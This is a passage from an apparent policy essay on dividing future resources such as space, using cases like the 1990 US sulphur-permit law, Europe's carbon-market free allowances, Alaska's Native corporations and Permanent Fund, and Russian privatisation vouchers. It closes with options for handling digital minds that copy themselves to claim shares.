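| First possession | Arriving or filing first | None, unless it ends all new claims |
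| Shares by wealth | Getting rich before the division | Later wealth brings no extra space |
| Equal shares for everyone alive | Having more children before the date | Later births bring no extra shares |
| Reserve for latecomers | Taking whatever the reserve leaves out, or gaining influence over later releases | Little, because latecomers still qualify |
| Auction or lease with shared proceeds | Saving money to bid | Fixes who gets paid but not who can bid |

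An auction gives people less reason to accumulate wealth than a wealth rule does. At today's level of wealth, a wealth rule would give someone one more galaxy for every extra $25,000 she owned, and she would keep the money. In an auction at the same price, she would have to spend it.

A reserve makes the initial prize smaller. If 99 per cent of space stays unassigned, ten equal rivals compete for a prize of 1 instead of 100, and together they spend 0.9 instead of 90. This works only if the winners can't use what they gain to take over the reserve.

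If everyone gets an equal share, people have little to compete for except a place on the list of recipients. Notes on space property from the Foresight Institute warn that a head count for a resource dividend would have to be instantaneous, or people would have children or migrate to collect more. Counting people as of a date that had already passed would prevent this. If shares depended on wealth instead, using a past date would also stop people from racing to get rich, but the people who were richest on that date would still get the most.

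Nobody will change their behaviour because of an announcement they don't believe. In the early nineteenth century, the US government planned to auction much of its western land, but squatters often moved in first and banded together to scare off other bidders. In 1841 Congress let squatters buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price before the auction, so later squatters had good reason to expect the same. The government went on to give away far more land. Anderson and Martin (1987) count nearly 592 million acres of grants by 1923, and argue that an auction system had become a contest for political favours.

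MacAskill and Moorhouse see an advantage in making a binding agreement before anyone knows who will lead in AI. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one had won, it would lose that reason to share. If governments announced a division but could not enforce it on the winner, they might only draw attention to how much there was to win.

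## Whether agreement requires paying incumbents, and whether it can be undone

People who already use a resource can often stop governments from passing a rule to allocate it. Many defenders of grandfathering rely on this point rather than on fairness. They say that governments would never have limited pollution without giving polluters free permits, and that a limit with an unfair division of permits is better than no limit.

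Suppose a limit would be worth €100 billion to the public and cost the polluters €20 billion. If the polluters can block it, paying them €20 billion is clearly better for everyone else than having no limit, and even €60 billion might be worth paying. But this justifies free permits only if the polluters really could block the limit and nothing cheaper would win them over. When a scheme with free permits passes, that shows only that the permits were enough to get agreement, not that they were necessary.

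### The sulphur programme of 1990

Coal-fired power stations in the American Midwest emitted much of the sulphur dioxide that fell as acid rain on the north-eastern states and Canada. Bills to control these emissions failed in Congress throughout the 1980s, largely because coal states opposed them. The law that passed in 1990 aimed to cut emissions by 10 million tons, about half their 1980 level, as Stavins (2005) explains in *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*. The law's first phase covered the 263 most polluting generating units, at 110 power stations.

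Each of these units received free permits according to how much fuel it had burned in 1985–87. The basic formula allowed 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units. A unit that used to emit 5 pounds therefore got permits for half its emissions, while one that emitted 4 pounds got permits for 62.5 per cent. The government held back about 3 per cent of the permits for a yearly auction and returned the revenue to the power companies.

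*The Political Economy of Allowance Allocations*, a chapter in a book on the programme, describes the division of permits as integral to writing a law that both houses of Congress would pass and President Bush would sign. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, looked more closely at who got the permits and why. Congress never voted on the division separately, so they worked out how members would have voted if each had wanted as many permits as possible for their own state. On that assumption, the actual division would have beaten plausible alternatives.

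Lobbying clearly influenced the result. The rules for the second phase, which began in 2000, included dozens of special provisions for particular states and kinds of plant. But Joskow and Schmalensee found that simple theories of lobbying explained the outcome poorly. The states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal had the most to lose, yet they failed to stop the law and did rather badly when the second-phase allowances were divided.

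This is good evidence that Congress used free permits to build a majority. It is weaker evidence that an auction would have failed, because the alternatives in these imaginary votes were other ways of giving permits away. An auction probably still would have failed. Regulators then based most electricity prices on what companies had spent, so families in Ohio and Indiana would have paid for auctioned permits through their bills. Their senators had reason to want free permits whatever they thought of power companies.

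Congress didn't pay everyone who stood to lose. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed generous benefits for coal miners who lost their jobs. The Senate rejected his plan by one vote, then passed the bill without it a few days later, 89 to 11. The final law gave displaced workers some help with retraining, but nothing comparable to the permits. Compensation seems to have depended more on a group's power to block the law than on how much it lost.

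The power companies' losses were also smaller than many people had expected. Some early forecasts put the price of a permit above $1,000, but by 1996 permits sold for less than $100. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), Schmalensee and Stavins attribute a substantial part of the low cost to an earlier deregulation of the railways, which was not intended as an environmental measure. Cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable for Midwestern power stations. A government that compensates incumbents in advance has to rely on forecasts of their losses, and the incumbents have an incentive to encourage high ones.

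### Europe in 2005

In 1992 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed a carbon tax with relief for energy-intensive firms. Taxes required the consent of every member state, and the proposal failed. The Commission then turned to tradable permits, which counted as environmental policy and needed only a large majority of governments. The 2003 law that created the carbon market required governments to give away at least 95 per cent of permits in 2005–07 and at least 90 per cent in 2008–12.

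*Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says that free permits helped to build support for the market at the start. This is very likely true, since German industry had fought against a compulsory scheme and the German government insisted on free permits. But the voting rule changed too. A single government could veto the tax but not the market, so it is hard to tell how much difference the free permits made.

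Each government could have auctioned up to 5 per cent of its permits in the first period, but only Denmark, Hungary, Ireland and Lithuania auctioned any, and together they sold about 0.1 per cent of the European total. Governments presumably worried that their own companies would have to pay for permits while competitors in neighbouring countries did not. As a result, most power companies received free permits worth much more than their losses.

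### States that auctioned from the start

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is the main counterexample. It limits carbon emissions from power stations in a group of north-eastern US states. Ten states took part when it began in 2009, and they auctioned about 90 per cent of the permits from the start.

Most of these states had already deregulated their electricity markets, so free permits would have given power companies the same kind of windfall as in Europe. Because many local utilities had also sold their power stations to independent companies, the permits would have gone to the new owners and done nothing for the utilities' customers. A politician who wanted to protect households therefore had a reason to prefer an auction, which was almost the reverse of the politics in Ohio in 1990.

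The auctions also created supporters. When seven governors agreed on the plan in 2005, they set aside at least a quarter of the permits to benefit consumers or clean energy, and most states set aside far more. They spent much of the revenue on making homes and businesses more energy-efficient, which gave contractors and environmental groups a reason to defend the auctions.

It helped that little money was at stake. At the first auction, permits sold for $3.07 a ton, so a coal-fired station would pay about $3 for each megawatt-hour, compared with €17 when European permits cost €20. The limit was also generous. Emissions in 2009 were about a third below it, partly because of the recession and cheap gas. RGGI shows that a carbon market can start without free permits, but it would have been a harder test at ten times the price.

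An auction may also leave a scheme with fewer powerful defenders. New Jersey left RGGI at the end of 2011 and returned in 2020, while Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023. If its state left, a power company with a large stock of free permits would lose an asset, whereas one that buys permits each year would mostly save money. Paying incumbents can therefore help keep an agreement in force, although incumbents who would prefer no limit at all might still welcome its end.

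### How Europe moved to auctions

Europe's permits covered only a few years at a time, so governments had to decide again for each period how to divide them. This gave them a chance to stop favouring power companies without taking back anything they had already promised.

| Period | Power companies | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–07 | At least 95% of all permits free | Same rule |
| 2008–12 | At least 90% of all permits free | Same rule |
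| 2013–20 | None free, except in eight poorer countries | Up to 100% of a benchmark for exposed industries; 80% falling to 30% for others |
| 2021–30 | None free, except in three poorer countries | Up to 100% for exposed industries until the border charge replaces it; 30% falling to zero for most others |

The benchmark is based on the most efficient plants making each product, so a dirty steelworks doesn't get permits for everything it emits. Industries count as exposed if carbon costs might drive production to countries with weaker rules.

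According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), power companies lost their free permits because they could pass the cost on to customers. But European leaders wanted a unanimous deal in December 2008, and Poland, which got most of its electricity from coal, threatened to block it. Ten countries with incomes well below the average won the right to keep giving their power companies free permits, on condition that the companies invested an equal amount in modernisation. Eight used this right, handing out more than 479 million permits between 2013 and 2018.

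The auditors found that most of the value went into refurbishing coal-fired power stations. Emissions per unit of electricity fell much less in the countries that gave their power companies free permits than in those that didn't. The exception may still have been worth making, because it involved far fewer permits than the rest of the power industry stopped getting.

Industry gave up much less. European law calls free permits "transitional and exceptional", but the European Court of Auditors found that they still made up more than 40 per cent of the total in 2013–20 and at the start of the next period. It also found that the rules took little account of which industries could raise their prices. Bruegel reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9 per cent between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30 per cent in the energy sector. Part of that gap arises because a coal-fired power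 station is much easier to replace than a blast furnace.

In 2023 the EU adopted a plan to end free permits for some of these industries too. Its carbon border charge makes importers of steel, cement and several other goods pay for the carbon emitted in making them, which weakens the argument that European producers need protection. As the charge is phased in, free permits for those goods are due to fall from 97.5 per cent of the benchmark in 2026 to 51.5 per cent in 2030 and zero in 2034. Exporters still have grounds for complaint, because the charge doesn't help them compete in foreign markets.

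### The 2026 review

In June 2026, during the first year of the phase-out, national governments approved stricter benchmarks only after the Commission had promised industry more free permits, as Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*. On 17 July the Commission proposed to move the end of free permits for industries under the border charge from 2034 to 2038. Other exposed industries could also get free permits for up to 100 per cent of their benchmark until 2038, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026).

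From 2028, the proposal would also restore 15 per cent of the free permits that the phase-out removes, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), a summary by an international partnership of governments that run carbon markets. A steelworks due to get free permits for 51.5 per cent of its benchmark in 2030 would instead get them for about 59 per cent.

In return, companies would have to invest in cutting emissions. A cement maker due free permits worth €100 million over five years from 2031, for example, would have to plan to invest €100 million in Europe. It would receive 80 per cent of the permits once officials approved the plan, and the rest only after it had made the investment and significantly cut its emissions. In *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, objects that a company that never invests would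 lose only the last 20 per cent. The cement maker would then keep permits worth €80 million, unless it moved production out of the EU.

Even these conditions were becoming the main point of friction between governments in July, according to diplomats quoted in Makuch's *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (2026). In November, negotiators provisionally agreed on a separate measure that gives energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free permits in 2026–30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). The extra permits would be worth roughly €8 billion at 2024 prices.

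The main reform is not yet law. On 7 December the European Parliament's environment committee backed a version with slightly deeper emission cuts but significantly more free permits than the Commission wanted, according to *Reaction* (2026), a statement by the climate campaign network CAN Europe. The Euronews headline *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) indicates that the reform could still run into trouble. Environment ministers were due to discuss it on 11 December, and EU leaders want a final agreement by the end of March 2027.

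Europe's record on ending temporary privileges is therefore mixed. Power companies lost their free permits in 2013 and haven't got them back in most countries. Industry has repeatedly won extensions, helped by the threat of moving abroad, which a power company serving local customers can't make as easily. An end date is a weak safeguard when the politicians who set it can postpone it. By the Commission's figures, the market has raised more than €270 billion in revenue since 2013, while permits worth around €255 billion were given away.

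### What a government may take back

A government can cancel a right more easily if the law never treated it as property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, so the 1990 sulphur law includes a clause to keep its permits outside this requirement. Under the clause, a permit is a limited authorisation to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and the government may limit or end it. The model rules for RGGI contain a similar clause.

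Sulphur permits later lost almost all their value, and the government owed their owners nothing. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that power stations in eastern states would soon need at least two permits for each ton they emitted, and the price of a permit rose to about $1,600. A court struck down that rule in 2008. The agency's replacement, issued in 2011, created new permits that companies had to use instead, and by 2012 an old permit sold for less than a dollar.

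Congress did not have to vote to confiscate the permits, because stricter rules made the old limits irrelevant even though they still applied. This flexibility was useful because research had by then shown that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing far more people than anyone had realised in 1990. But companies that had cut their emissions early and saved their permits also lost out. Holders who think a right may become worthless have less reason to conserve whatever it entitles them to use.

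European law was less clear about what a permit was. In 2012 an English court treated European permits as a form of property in a case about stolen ones. The ruling has limited importance here, because a company can own the permits it already has without owning a right to receive more in the next period. Power companies kept their old permits in 2013 but stopped getting new ones free. The equivalent for space would be to grant rights to use a star for a fixed time, with no promise about what happens afterwards.

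### The transitional gains trap

Even when a government can legally end a privilege, the current holders may not be the people who profited from it. In 1975, Gordon Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap. The first holders of a privilege gain from it, but when they sell it, the price includes all the extra profit that buyers expect. Later holders therefore earn only an ordinary return on what they paid, and they would lose that investment if the government abolished the privilege.

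New York's taxi medallions, which are licences to operate yellow cabs, are a standard example. The city limited their number in 1937, when one cost $10, and by 2014 they were selling for more than $1 million. If the limit raises a cab's profits by $50,000 a year and buyers expect a return of 5 per cent, they will pay $1 million for a medallion. A driver who borrows the whole price at 5 per cent then pays all the extra profit to the bank as interest. If the city lifts the limit, the seller keeps the $1 million and the driver still owes the bank $1 million.

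The trap explains why drivers fought so hard to keep a limit that made them no richer. It also strengthens their moral case, since they had bought what the law invited them to buy. But fighting didn't protect them from companies such as Uber, which put tens of thousands of cars on the streets without medallions. Within a few years, some medallions sold for less than $200,000. Many drivers went bankrupt, and in 2021 the city agreed to help reduce their debts.

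Governments can escape the trap by compensating incumbents. The Australian state of Victoria abolished its taxi licences in 2017, paying A$100,000 for an owner's first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. It funded the payments through a levy of up to a dollar on each trip. Some owners still lost heavily because they had paid several times as much for their licences.

An expiry date known in advance avoids most of the problem. If the medallion in the example lasted only twenty years, a buyer would pay about $623,000 for it at the start and about $48,000 with one year left. When it expired, the holder would lose nothing that he had paid for. He would still like an extension, and Europe's steelmakers show how hard holders may work to get one.

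Tradable claims to space would create the same problem. Suppose a government gives every living person a galaxy and decides fifty years later that people born after the handout should have a share. Many of the original recipients will have sold their galaxies and spent the money, so the government would have to take them from buyers who paid full price. The waiting period suggested in the supplement to *AI 2040* would help, because until the first sales nobody would have paid for a galaxy and a mistake would be easier to correct. An outright auction would put every holder in the position of the indebted driver from the first day, which makes permanent rights harder to revoke fairly when the government has sold them than when it has given them away.

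### What a small share could buy

If the new resources are large enough, it might be possible to pay off incumbents and still keep nearly everything for other people. As an illustration, suppose that today's resources total one unit and that incumbents own all of it, which exaggerates what they have to lose. If resources grow a thousandfold, the new total is 1,000 units. One per cent of that would give incumbents 10 units, ten times what they had.

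| Growth in total resources | Share that leaves incumbents no worse off | What 1% of the new total gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | A tenth of what they had |
| 100 times | 1% | The same as they had |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 10 times what they had |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 10,000 times what they had |

The first row shows that compensating incumbents would be expensive if the expansion were fairly modest. But if energy supplies grew a billionfold, as MacAskill thinks the solar system would allow, the share needed to compensate them would be tiny.

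This calculation gives the amount incumbents need to avoid a loss, but they may be able to demand far more. If the thousandfold growth can't happen without their cooperation, they can ask for a share of the gain. Splitting the gain equally between incumbents and everyone else would give incumbents about 500 units. The sulphur law suggests that how much incumbents receive can depend at least as much on their power as on their losses.

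Some incumbents may also think they could take the new resources by force or by getting there first. Suppose someone who refuses the 1 per cent has some chance of winning all 1,000 units and otherwise keeps the one she has. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to her, she will accept 10 units unless her chance of winning is above one in three. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, she will refuse whenever her chance is above about 0.9 per cent. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life could reasonably have the first attitude. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with her descendants or a civilisation she admires is more likely to have the second, and would want a very large share before she agreed.

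Some incumbents may care more about their relative position than about how much they own. In the illustration, incumbents go from owning everything to owning 1 per cent. They could buy ten times as much as before, but they would have lost control of the world to other people. A government that values military superiority might see this as a defeat, however rich its citizens became. Offering it more galaxies would not help much unless the offer also protected it from whoever held the other 99 per cent.

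The concessions needed to reach an agreement also depend on how many parties can block it. If 100 governments each have a veto and each holds out for a seemingly small 1 per cent, nothing is left for anyone else. Europe's proposed carbon tax needed unanimity and failed, while its carbon market could be adopted even if a few governments objected. Requiring only a large majority would reduce the concessions needed, but a country that can launch its own probes may ignore the vote.

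Incumbents also have to believe they will be paid. Once they give up the power to block a division, other people may have little reason to keep their promise. If an incumbent thinks she has only a 5 per cent chance of receiving her 10 units, the offer is worth half a unit on average, less than she already has. At the same odds, an offer of 10 per cent of the new total would be worth 5 units on average. A guaranteed 1 per cent would be worth 10 units and leave 99 per cent for everyone else.

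## Who may claim when people keep being born or copied

If incumbents accepted 1 per cent of the new resources, someone would still have to decide who gets the rest. A closed roll would limit claims to people who qualified on a single day, while an open roll would keep admitting claimants, each of whom would slightly reduce everyone else's share. Alaska has tried both, each time because of the oil at Prudhoe Bay.

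### The Alaska Native settlement

Oil companies needed a pipeline across Alaska, but Alaska Natives had unsettled claims to much of the land. Congress settled these claims with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, which became law on 18 December 1971. The act extinguished the claims in return for 44 million acres and $962.5 million (Blair 2016, *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*). New corporations would manage the land and money: twelve regional ones in Alaska, a thirteenth for Natives living elsewhere, and more than 200 for individual villages.

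The shareholders were people with at least one-quarter Native ancestry who were alive that day. Each received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents got another 100 in a village corporation. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* reports that the roll closed at 11:59 p.m. and that roughly 74,000 people had enrolled by 1973. Congress treated the act as settling a legal claim, so it counted only living people as parties. A child born the following week could get shares only from a relative, since nobody may sell them.

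Fifty years later, the Anchorage Daily News (2021) interviewed Justin Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four who was renting an old metal hut outside Utqiagvik, on Alaska's north coast. The village corporation had received 340 square miles of land nearby and offered building plots to its original shareholders. Gatten had inherited ten shares from his mother, but they didn't entitle him to a plot. The cutoff date also divided families. Joe Nelson, who chairs the regional corporation Sealaska, was an original shareholder, but his sister was born a few years too late to be one.

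Congress amended the act in 1988 to let corporations issue new shares to Natives born after the cut-off, and in 1992 to let them include descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry. It left the decision to existing shareholders, by a majority of the shares represented at a meeting, so people born too late had no say unless a relative had left or given them shares.

Six of the twelve regional corporations in Alaska have admitted people born later. The table shows five of them, but not Calista, which opened its roll in 2015. It also includes Koniag, which admitted only people who had missed the original enrolment. The figures come from the US Government Accountability Office's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012).

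| Corporation | Who could join later | Shareholders in 1982 | Shareholders in 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Slope | Children of shareholders | 3,738 | 11,090 |
| NANA | Children of shareholders | 4,828 | 12,923 |
| Doyon | Children of shareholders, with one-quarter Native ancestry | 9,061 | 18,536 |
| Sealaska | Adult descendants, with one-quarter Native ancestry | 15,787 | 21,263 |
| Ahtna | Descendants, with one-quarter Native ancestry | 1,074 | 1,751 |
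| Koniag | Only people who had missed the original enrolment | 3,342 | 3,696 |

Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because several heirs can split one person's shares. But Koniag's roll grew by only 11 per cent, while Arctic Slope's nearly tripled.

Latecomers generally got worse terms. All five corporations in the table that admitted them issued shares that last only for the holder's lifetime and then return to the corporation. Original shares pass to heirs, so the descendants of an original shareholder who had few children keep an advantage for generations. Doyon gives a child 30 shares at birth and another 70 at age 18. Kuukpik, a village corporation, gave descendants 50 shares and promised five more a year for ten years. When Sealaska opened its roll in 2007, it also gave elders 100 extra non-voting shares to protect them from dilution.

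Dilution is the main reason that most corporations haven't followed. By 2021 only about a dozen of the roughly 200 regional and village corporations had issued shares to descendants. Afognak, a village corporation with a large government contracting business, was paying about $20,000 a year to anyone with 100 shares. Doubling the number of shares would cut that to $10,000 if profits stayed the same. Gerad Godfrey, a former board member, was born in 1972 and grew up watching three older siblings receive dividends, but he still opposes new shares. He told the Anchorage Daily News that the original shareholders had made the business possible by giving up their early timber profits, while cousins in another village were buying boats.

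This is a good argument for paying the original shareholders more, but a weaker one for excluding their grandchildren. The corporation started with land that no shareholder had created, and a baby born on 17 December 1971 received as many shares as anyone else.

Shareholders also disagree about how much money matters. Hallie Bissett inherited three shares in the Cook Inlet regional corporation, which sometimes paid her only $20 a quarter but allowed her to win a seat on its board. But new shareholders can dilute votes as well as dividends. When Sealaska proposed dropping its one-quarter ancestry requirement in 2022, a former vice president, Vikki Mata, objected on both grounds, according to KTOO (2022), a public radio station in Juneau. Sealaska (2022) had said the change would make up to 17,000 more descendants eligible, when it had about 23,000 shareholders. Shareholders approved the change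 by 57 per cent to 40, according to the Juneau Empire.

A corporation can admit new shareholders and still pay high dividends. Arctic Slope had been admitting later-born people for about two decades when it paid $64.26 a share in 2010, the most of any regional corporation, though it might have paid even more per share with fewer shareholders. It is also encouraging that thousands of shareholders voted to reduce their own shares, but they did so to admit their children and grandchildren. They might have voted differently on admitting strangers or software.

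### A dividend for every resident

Alaska's state government also became rich from the oil. Its whole budget was $124 million in 1969, and by 1981 it was receiving $3.7 billion a year from petroleum. In 1976 voters created the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral income must go into the fund, and the legislature may not spend the principal.

In 1980 Alaska's legislature decided to pay residents some of the fund's earnings. Each adult would get $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so someone who had lived there since then would get $1,050. Newcomers could join the scheme, but they would never catch up with earlier residents. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

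The state gave three reasons for the plan. Larger payments would encourage people to stay. They would also encourage residents to manage the fund carefully, because people who expected to share it equally with a much larger population might demand risky investments and quick profits before the newcomers arrived. Finally, the payments would reward residents for their past contributions.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three justifications in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), with one justice dissenting. Even if a growing dividend encouraged people to stay and to protect the fund, paying them for the 21 years before the law existed couldn't change what they had done in those years. The court also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. If a state could base a dividend on length of residence, it might do the same with university fees, government jobs or taxes, and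 so divide its citizens into a growing number of permanent classes.

The justices disagreed about the third reason. Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the plan was unlawful, but thought it could be reasonable to compensate people for hardship or service. She objected that the plan treated people who moved from other states as inferior. William Brennan replied that length of residence is a very poor measure of what anyone has contributed. The opinion also quoted an Alaskan legislator who pointed out that the state couldn't have built its pipeline without newcomers.

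Brennan seems right about residence. His point applies at least as strongly to a cut-off date for claims in space, since being alive on a certain day is even weaker evidence than residence that someone helped people reach space. On O'Connor's view, a government could reward people who did help, but it would have to identify them individually.

The U.S. Supreme Court also distinguished permanent classes from waiting periods. In earlier cases, states had made new residents wait for certain benefits but then treated them like everyone else. Even after fifty years in Alaska, the Zobels would still have received less than someone who had come in 1959.

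Alaska's legislature had an equal dividend ready, and in 1982 the state paid $1,000 to every resident who qualified, including children. Today people generally have to live in the state for a full calendar year to qualify. The payment has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and it was $1,000 in 2025.

Alaska's warning about equal shares has not come true so far. The state's population has grown by roughly two thirds since 1982, but the fund was still worth about $80 billion by 2025. The ban on spending the principal probably helped. The bigger threat to the dividend has come from politicians who need money for other things. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that he could, because the legislature had to approve the payment each year. An open roll can therefore protect latecomers from earlier claimants, but the government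 can still cut everyone's payment.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia fixed the list of claimants and let them sell their claims. From October 1992, the government offered a privatisation voucher to every citizen born by early September that year, nearly 150 million people in all. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and people could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

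Most people got far less. Inflation had destroyed their savings, many needed cash immediately, and hardly anyone could judge what a Soviet factory was worth. Vouchers sold for between a few dollars and about $20, and even at $20 all of them together were worth only about $3 billion. Hundreds of investment funds collected vouchers from the public, and many of these funds later collapsed or disappeared with the assets.

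When the programme ended in mid-1994, managers and workers owned about two thirds of the shares in a typical privatised company. Outsiders owned about a fifth, and the state had most of the rest. Managers then bought many of the workers' shares, sometimes by threatening to dismiss those who wouldn't sell.

This result came mainly from the terms given to insiders, rather than from the sale of vouchers. About three quarters of companies had chosen a scheme that let their managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the shares cheaply before outsiders could bid. The government had conceded this because managers might otherwise have blocked privatisation. Some entrepreneurs did use vouchers to build up large holdings, as Kakha Bendukidze did in Uralmash, a giant engineering works. But outside investors like him could bid only for the shares that insiders had left.

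Vouchers had even less to do with the most notorious fortunes. In late 1995, more than a year after the voucher programme ended, the government borrowed money from banks and gave them shares in about a dozen large companies as security. When it didn't repay the loans, the banks could sell the shares, often to their own associates. Vladimir Potanin's bank ran the auction for 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel and won it for $170 million, after disqualifying a rival that had offered about twice as much.

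Czechoslovakia's version suggests that restricting voucher sales would not have been enough. Adults there paid about a week's wages for a booklet of points, which they could use to bid for shares but were not supposed to sell. Most people handed their points to investment funds, some of which promised to return ten times the booklet's price. The funds collected around 70 per cent of the points in the first round, and some managers later stripped assets from the companies they controlled.

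The Russian cut-off date mattered little. A child born in October 1992 missed a voucher that her parents might have sold for $20, whereas someone born a few weeks too late for Afognak's roll could miss $20,000 a year. Shares in Alaska's Native corporations could not be sold, so the corporations stayed Native-owned and people left off the roll lost more. Russians on the roll gained little because other people controlled the companies.

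### When claimants can copy themselves

Human populations grow slowly enough for an open roll to adjust. Arctic Slope's roll took about thirty years to triple. But if a digital mind copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days, given enough computers to run them.

Suppose that eight billion people have equal claims to space, and one of them makes eight billion digital copies of herself. If each copy gets an equal claim, there are now 16 billion claimants, and she and her copies hold just over half of everything. If *N* people have claims and one of them makes *c* copies, her group holds this fraction of the total:

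(*c* + 1)/(*N* + *c*)

With 72 billion copies, the group would hold 90 per cent. She might not control all of it for long, because her copies would have different experiences and might come to disagree with her. But everyone else's share would still have shrunk.

A regular income has the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a government that gives everyone an equal basic income after AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans and multiply quickly, the government will soon run out of money unless it keeps cutting the payment, perhaps until it is too small to keep a human alive but still enough for a digital mind.

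Suppose a fund divides $80 trillion a year equally among all claimants, which gives eight billion people $10,000 each, and running a digital mind costs $100 a year. Someone who makes a copy can keep whatever it receives above $100, if the copy agrees to hand it over. Each extra copy lowers the payment to everyone else, so if only one person could make copies, she would earn most by stopping at about 72 billion, when everyone would get $1,000. But if many people can make copies, each ignores most of the harm to the rest, and copying remains profitable until the payment falls to $100. There would then be 800 billion claimants, and humans with no other income would starve.

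Elections are just as vulnerable to copying. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. Otherwise the copies could vote themselves a larger payment.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay for the research group Arb Research, challenges several steps in the argument about income. It points out that governments already give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more if they needed more to survive. The essay also notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that a digital mind would be cheaper to keep alive than a human.

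The objection about cost matters a great deal. In the example, if a digital mind cost $5,000 a year instead of $100, copying would stop once the payment had fallen by half, to $5,000, and humans could probably live on that. The comparison with disability benefits answers the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't solve the budget problem. Governments can afford those benefits partly because nobody can create a billion disabled people to collect them. If the fund first paid every human $2,000, it would have $64 trillion left, enough for 640 billion digital minds at $100 each but not for any more.

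### Counting copies as one claimant

The simplest remedy is to give a person and all her copies one share between them. This removes the reward for copying, because a group of any size gets the same total. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, where anyone who copied herself might have to split her vote with the copies.

Sharing might not be much of a hardship if the original share is large enough. If a woman's original share is 2.5 Milky Ways, she and her eight billion copies would have about 31 stars each. If they instead split an income of $10,000 a year, each would get about a ten-thousandth of a cent a year.

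For the copies, this works much like a cut-off date. Their group had one share on the day of the division and can never have more, no matter how long its members live or how little they still have in common. They are in the same position as Gatten, whose claim depended on how many shares his mother had and how she divided them. A rule could let copies claim separately after they had lived apart for, say, a century. That would replace the permanent exclusion with a waiting period, but a patient person could still make billions of copies now to gain more shares later.

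The rule must also define a copy. A company could change each new mind slightly, or design it from scratch, and claim it wasn't a copy of anyone. Regulators could close this loophole by counting every new digital mind against its creator's share, whether or not it resembled that creator.

### Making creators provide for new minds

Another remedy requires creators to pay for the minds they make. To explain why this might be acceptable, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond large enough to support each child.

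If a digital mind costs $100 a year to run and investments return 4 per cent, a $2,500 bond would support it indefinitely. Bonds for eight billion such minds would cost $20 trillion, so nobody would create them just to collect a basic income, especially if the bonds replaced their claims on the public fund. Each bond would have to be larger if running costs might rise, because a mind whose bond ran out would have no other support.

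A bond excludes people who want to create minds but can't afford to. It provides something for every new mind, whenever it arrives, so it isn't a cut-off date in the ordinary sense. But the money has to come from people who already have some, so if an early closed roll determined who was rich, it would also determine who could have descendants. Each new mind would then depend on its creator's generosity for anything above the legal minimum.

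Applying the same rule to human parents would prevent many poor people from having children. A government could exempt humans because they reproduce too slowly to cause the problem. Bostrom and Shulman accept that ease of copying may justify different rules for digital minds, even those with the same moral status as a human. This seems reasonable as long as the rule depends on how fast a being can reproduce, so that a human who learned to copy herself would lose the exemption.

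### Limiting reproduction

A government could instead issue a fixed number of permits for new minds each year and give each mind created under a permit a full share. This treats permitted latecomers better than the other remedies do, because they join on the same terms as everyone else. But steady growth would still eventually make the shares tiny, as it would if the government released space in stages.

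A limit on numbers mostly excludes minds that will never exist. If a mind is never created, nobody can complain of being turned away, although someone who thinks that happy lives make the world better may still regret the loss. The limit amounts to a cut-off date only if the government issues no permits for new minds. Who gets the permits also matters, because giving them away in proportion to existing wealth would be another form of grandfathering, applied to the right to have descendants.

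Minds created illegally would have the strongest complaint. They have done nothing wrong, but admitting them with full shares would reward whoever made them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of such copies to discourage their creation. A permanent limit would create a class like those the court rejected in Alaska. Punishing the creator and making her support the minds out of her own share would be fairer, but that works only if someone can catch her and she has enough to pay. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to inspect privately owned computers, which many people would find intolerable even if it protected their incomes.

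### Giving shares by need

A rule based on need would ignore claimants' ancestry and when they came into existence. A human might get $2,000 to live on and a digital mind $100. This avoids pushing humans below subsistence as long as the fund can pay everyone, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants, and when money runs short, someone has to decide whose needs come first.

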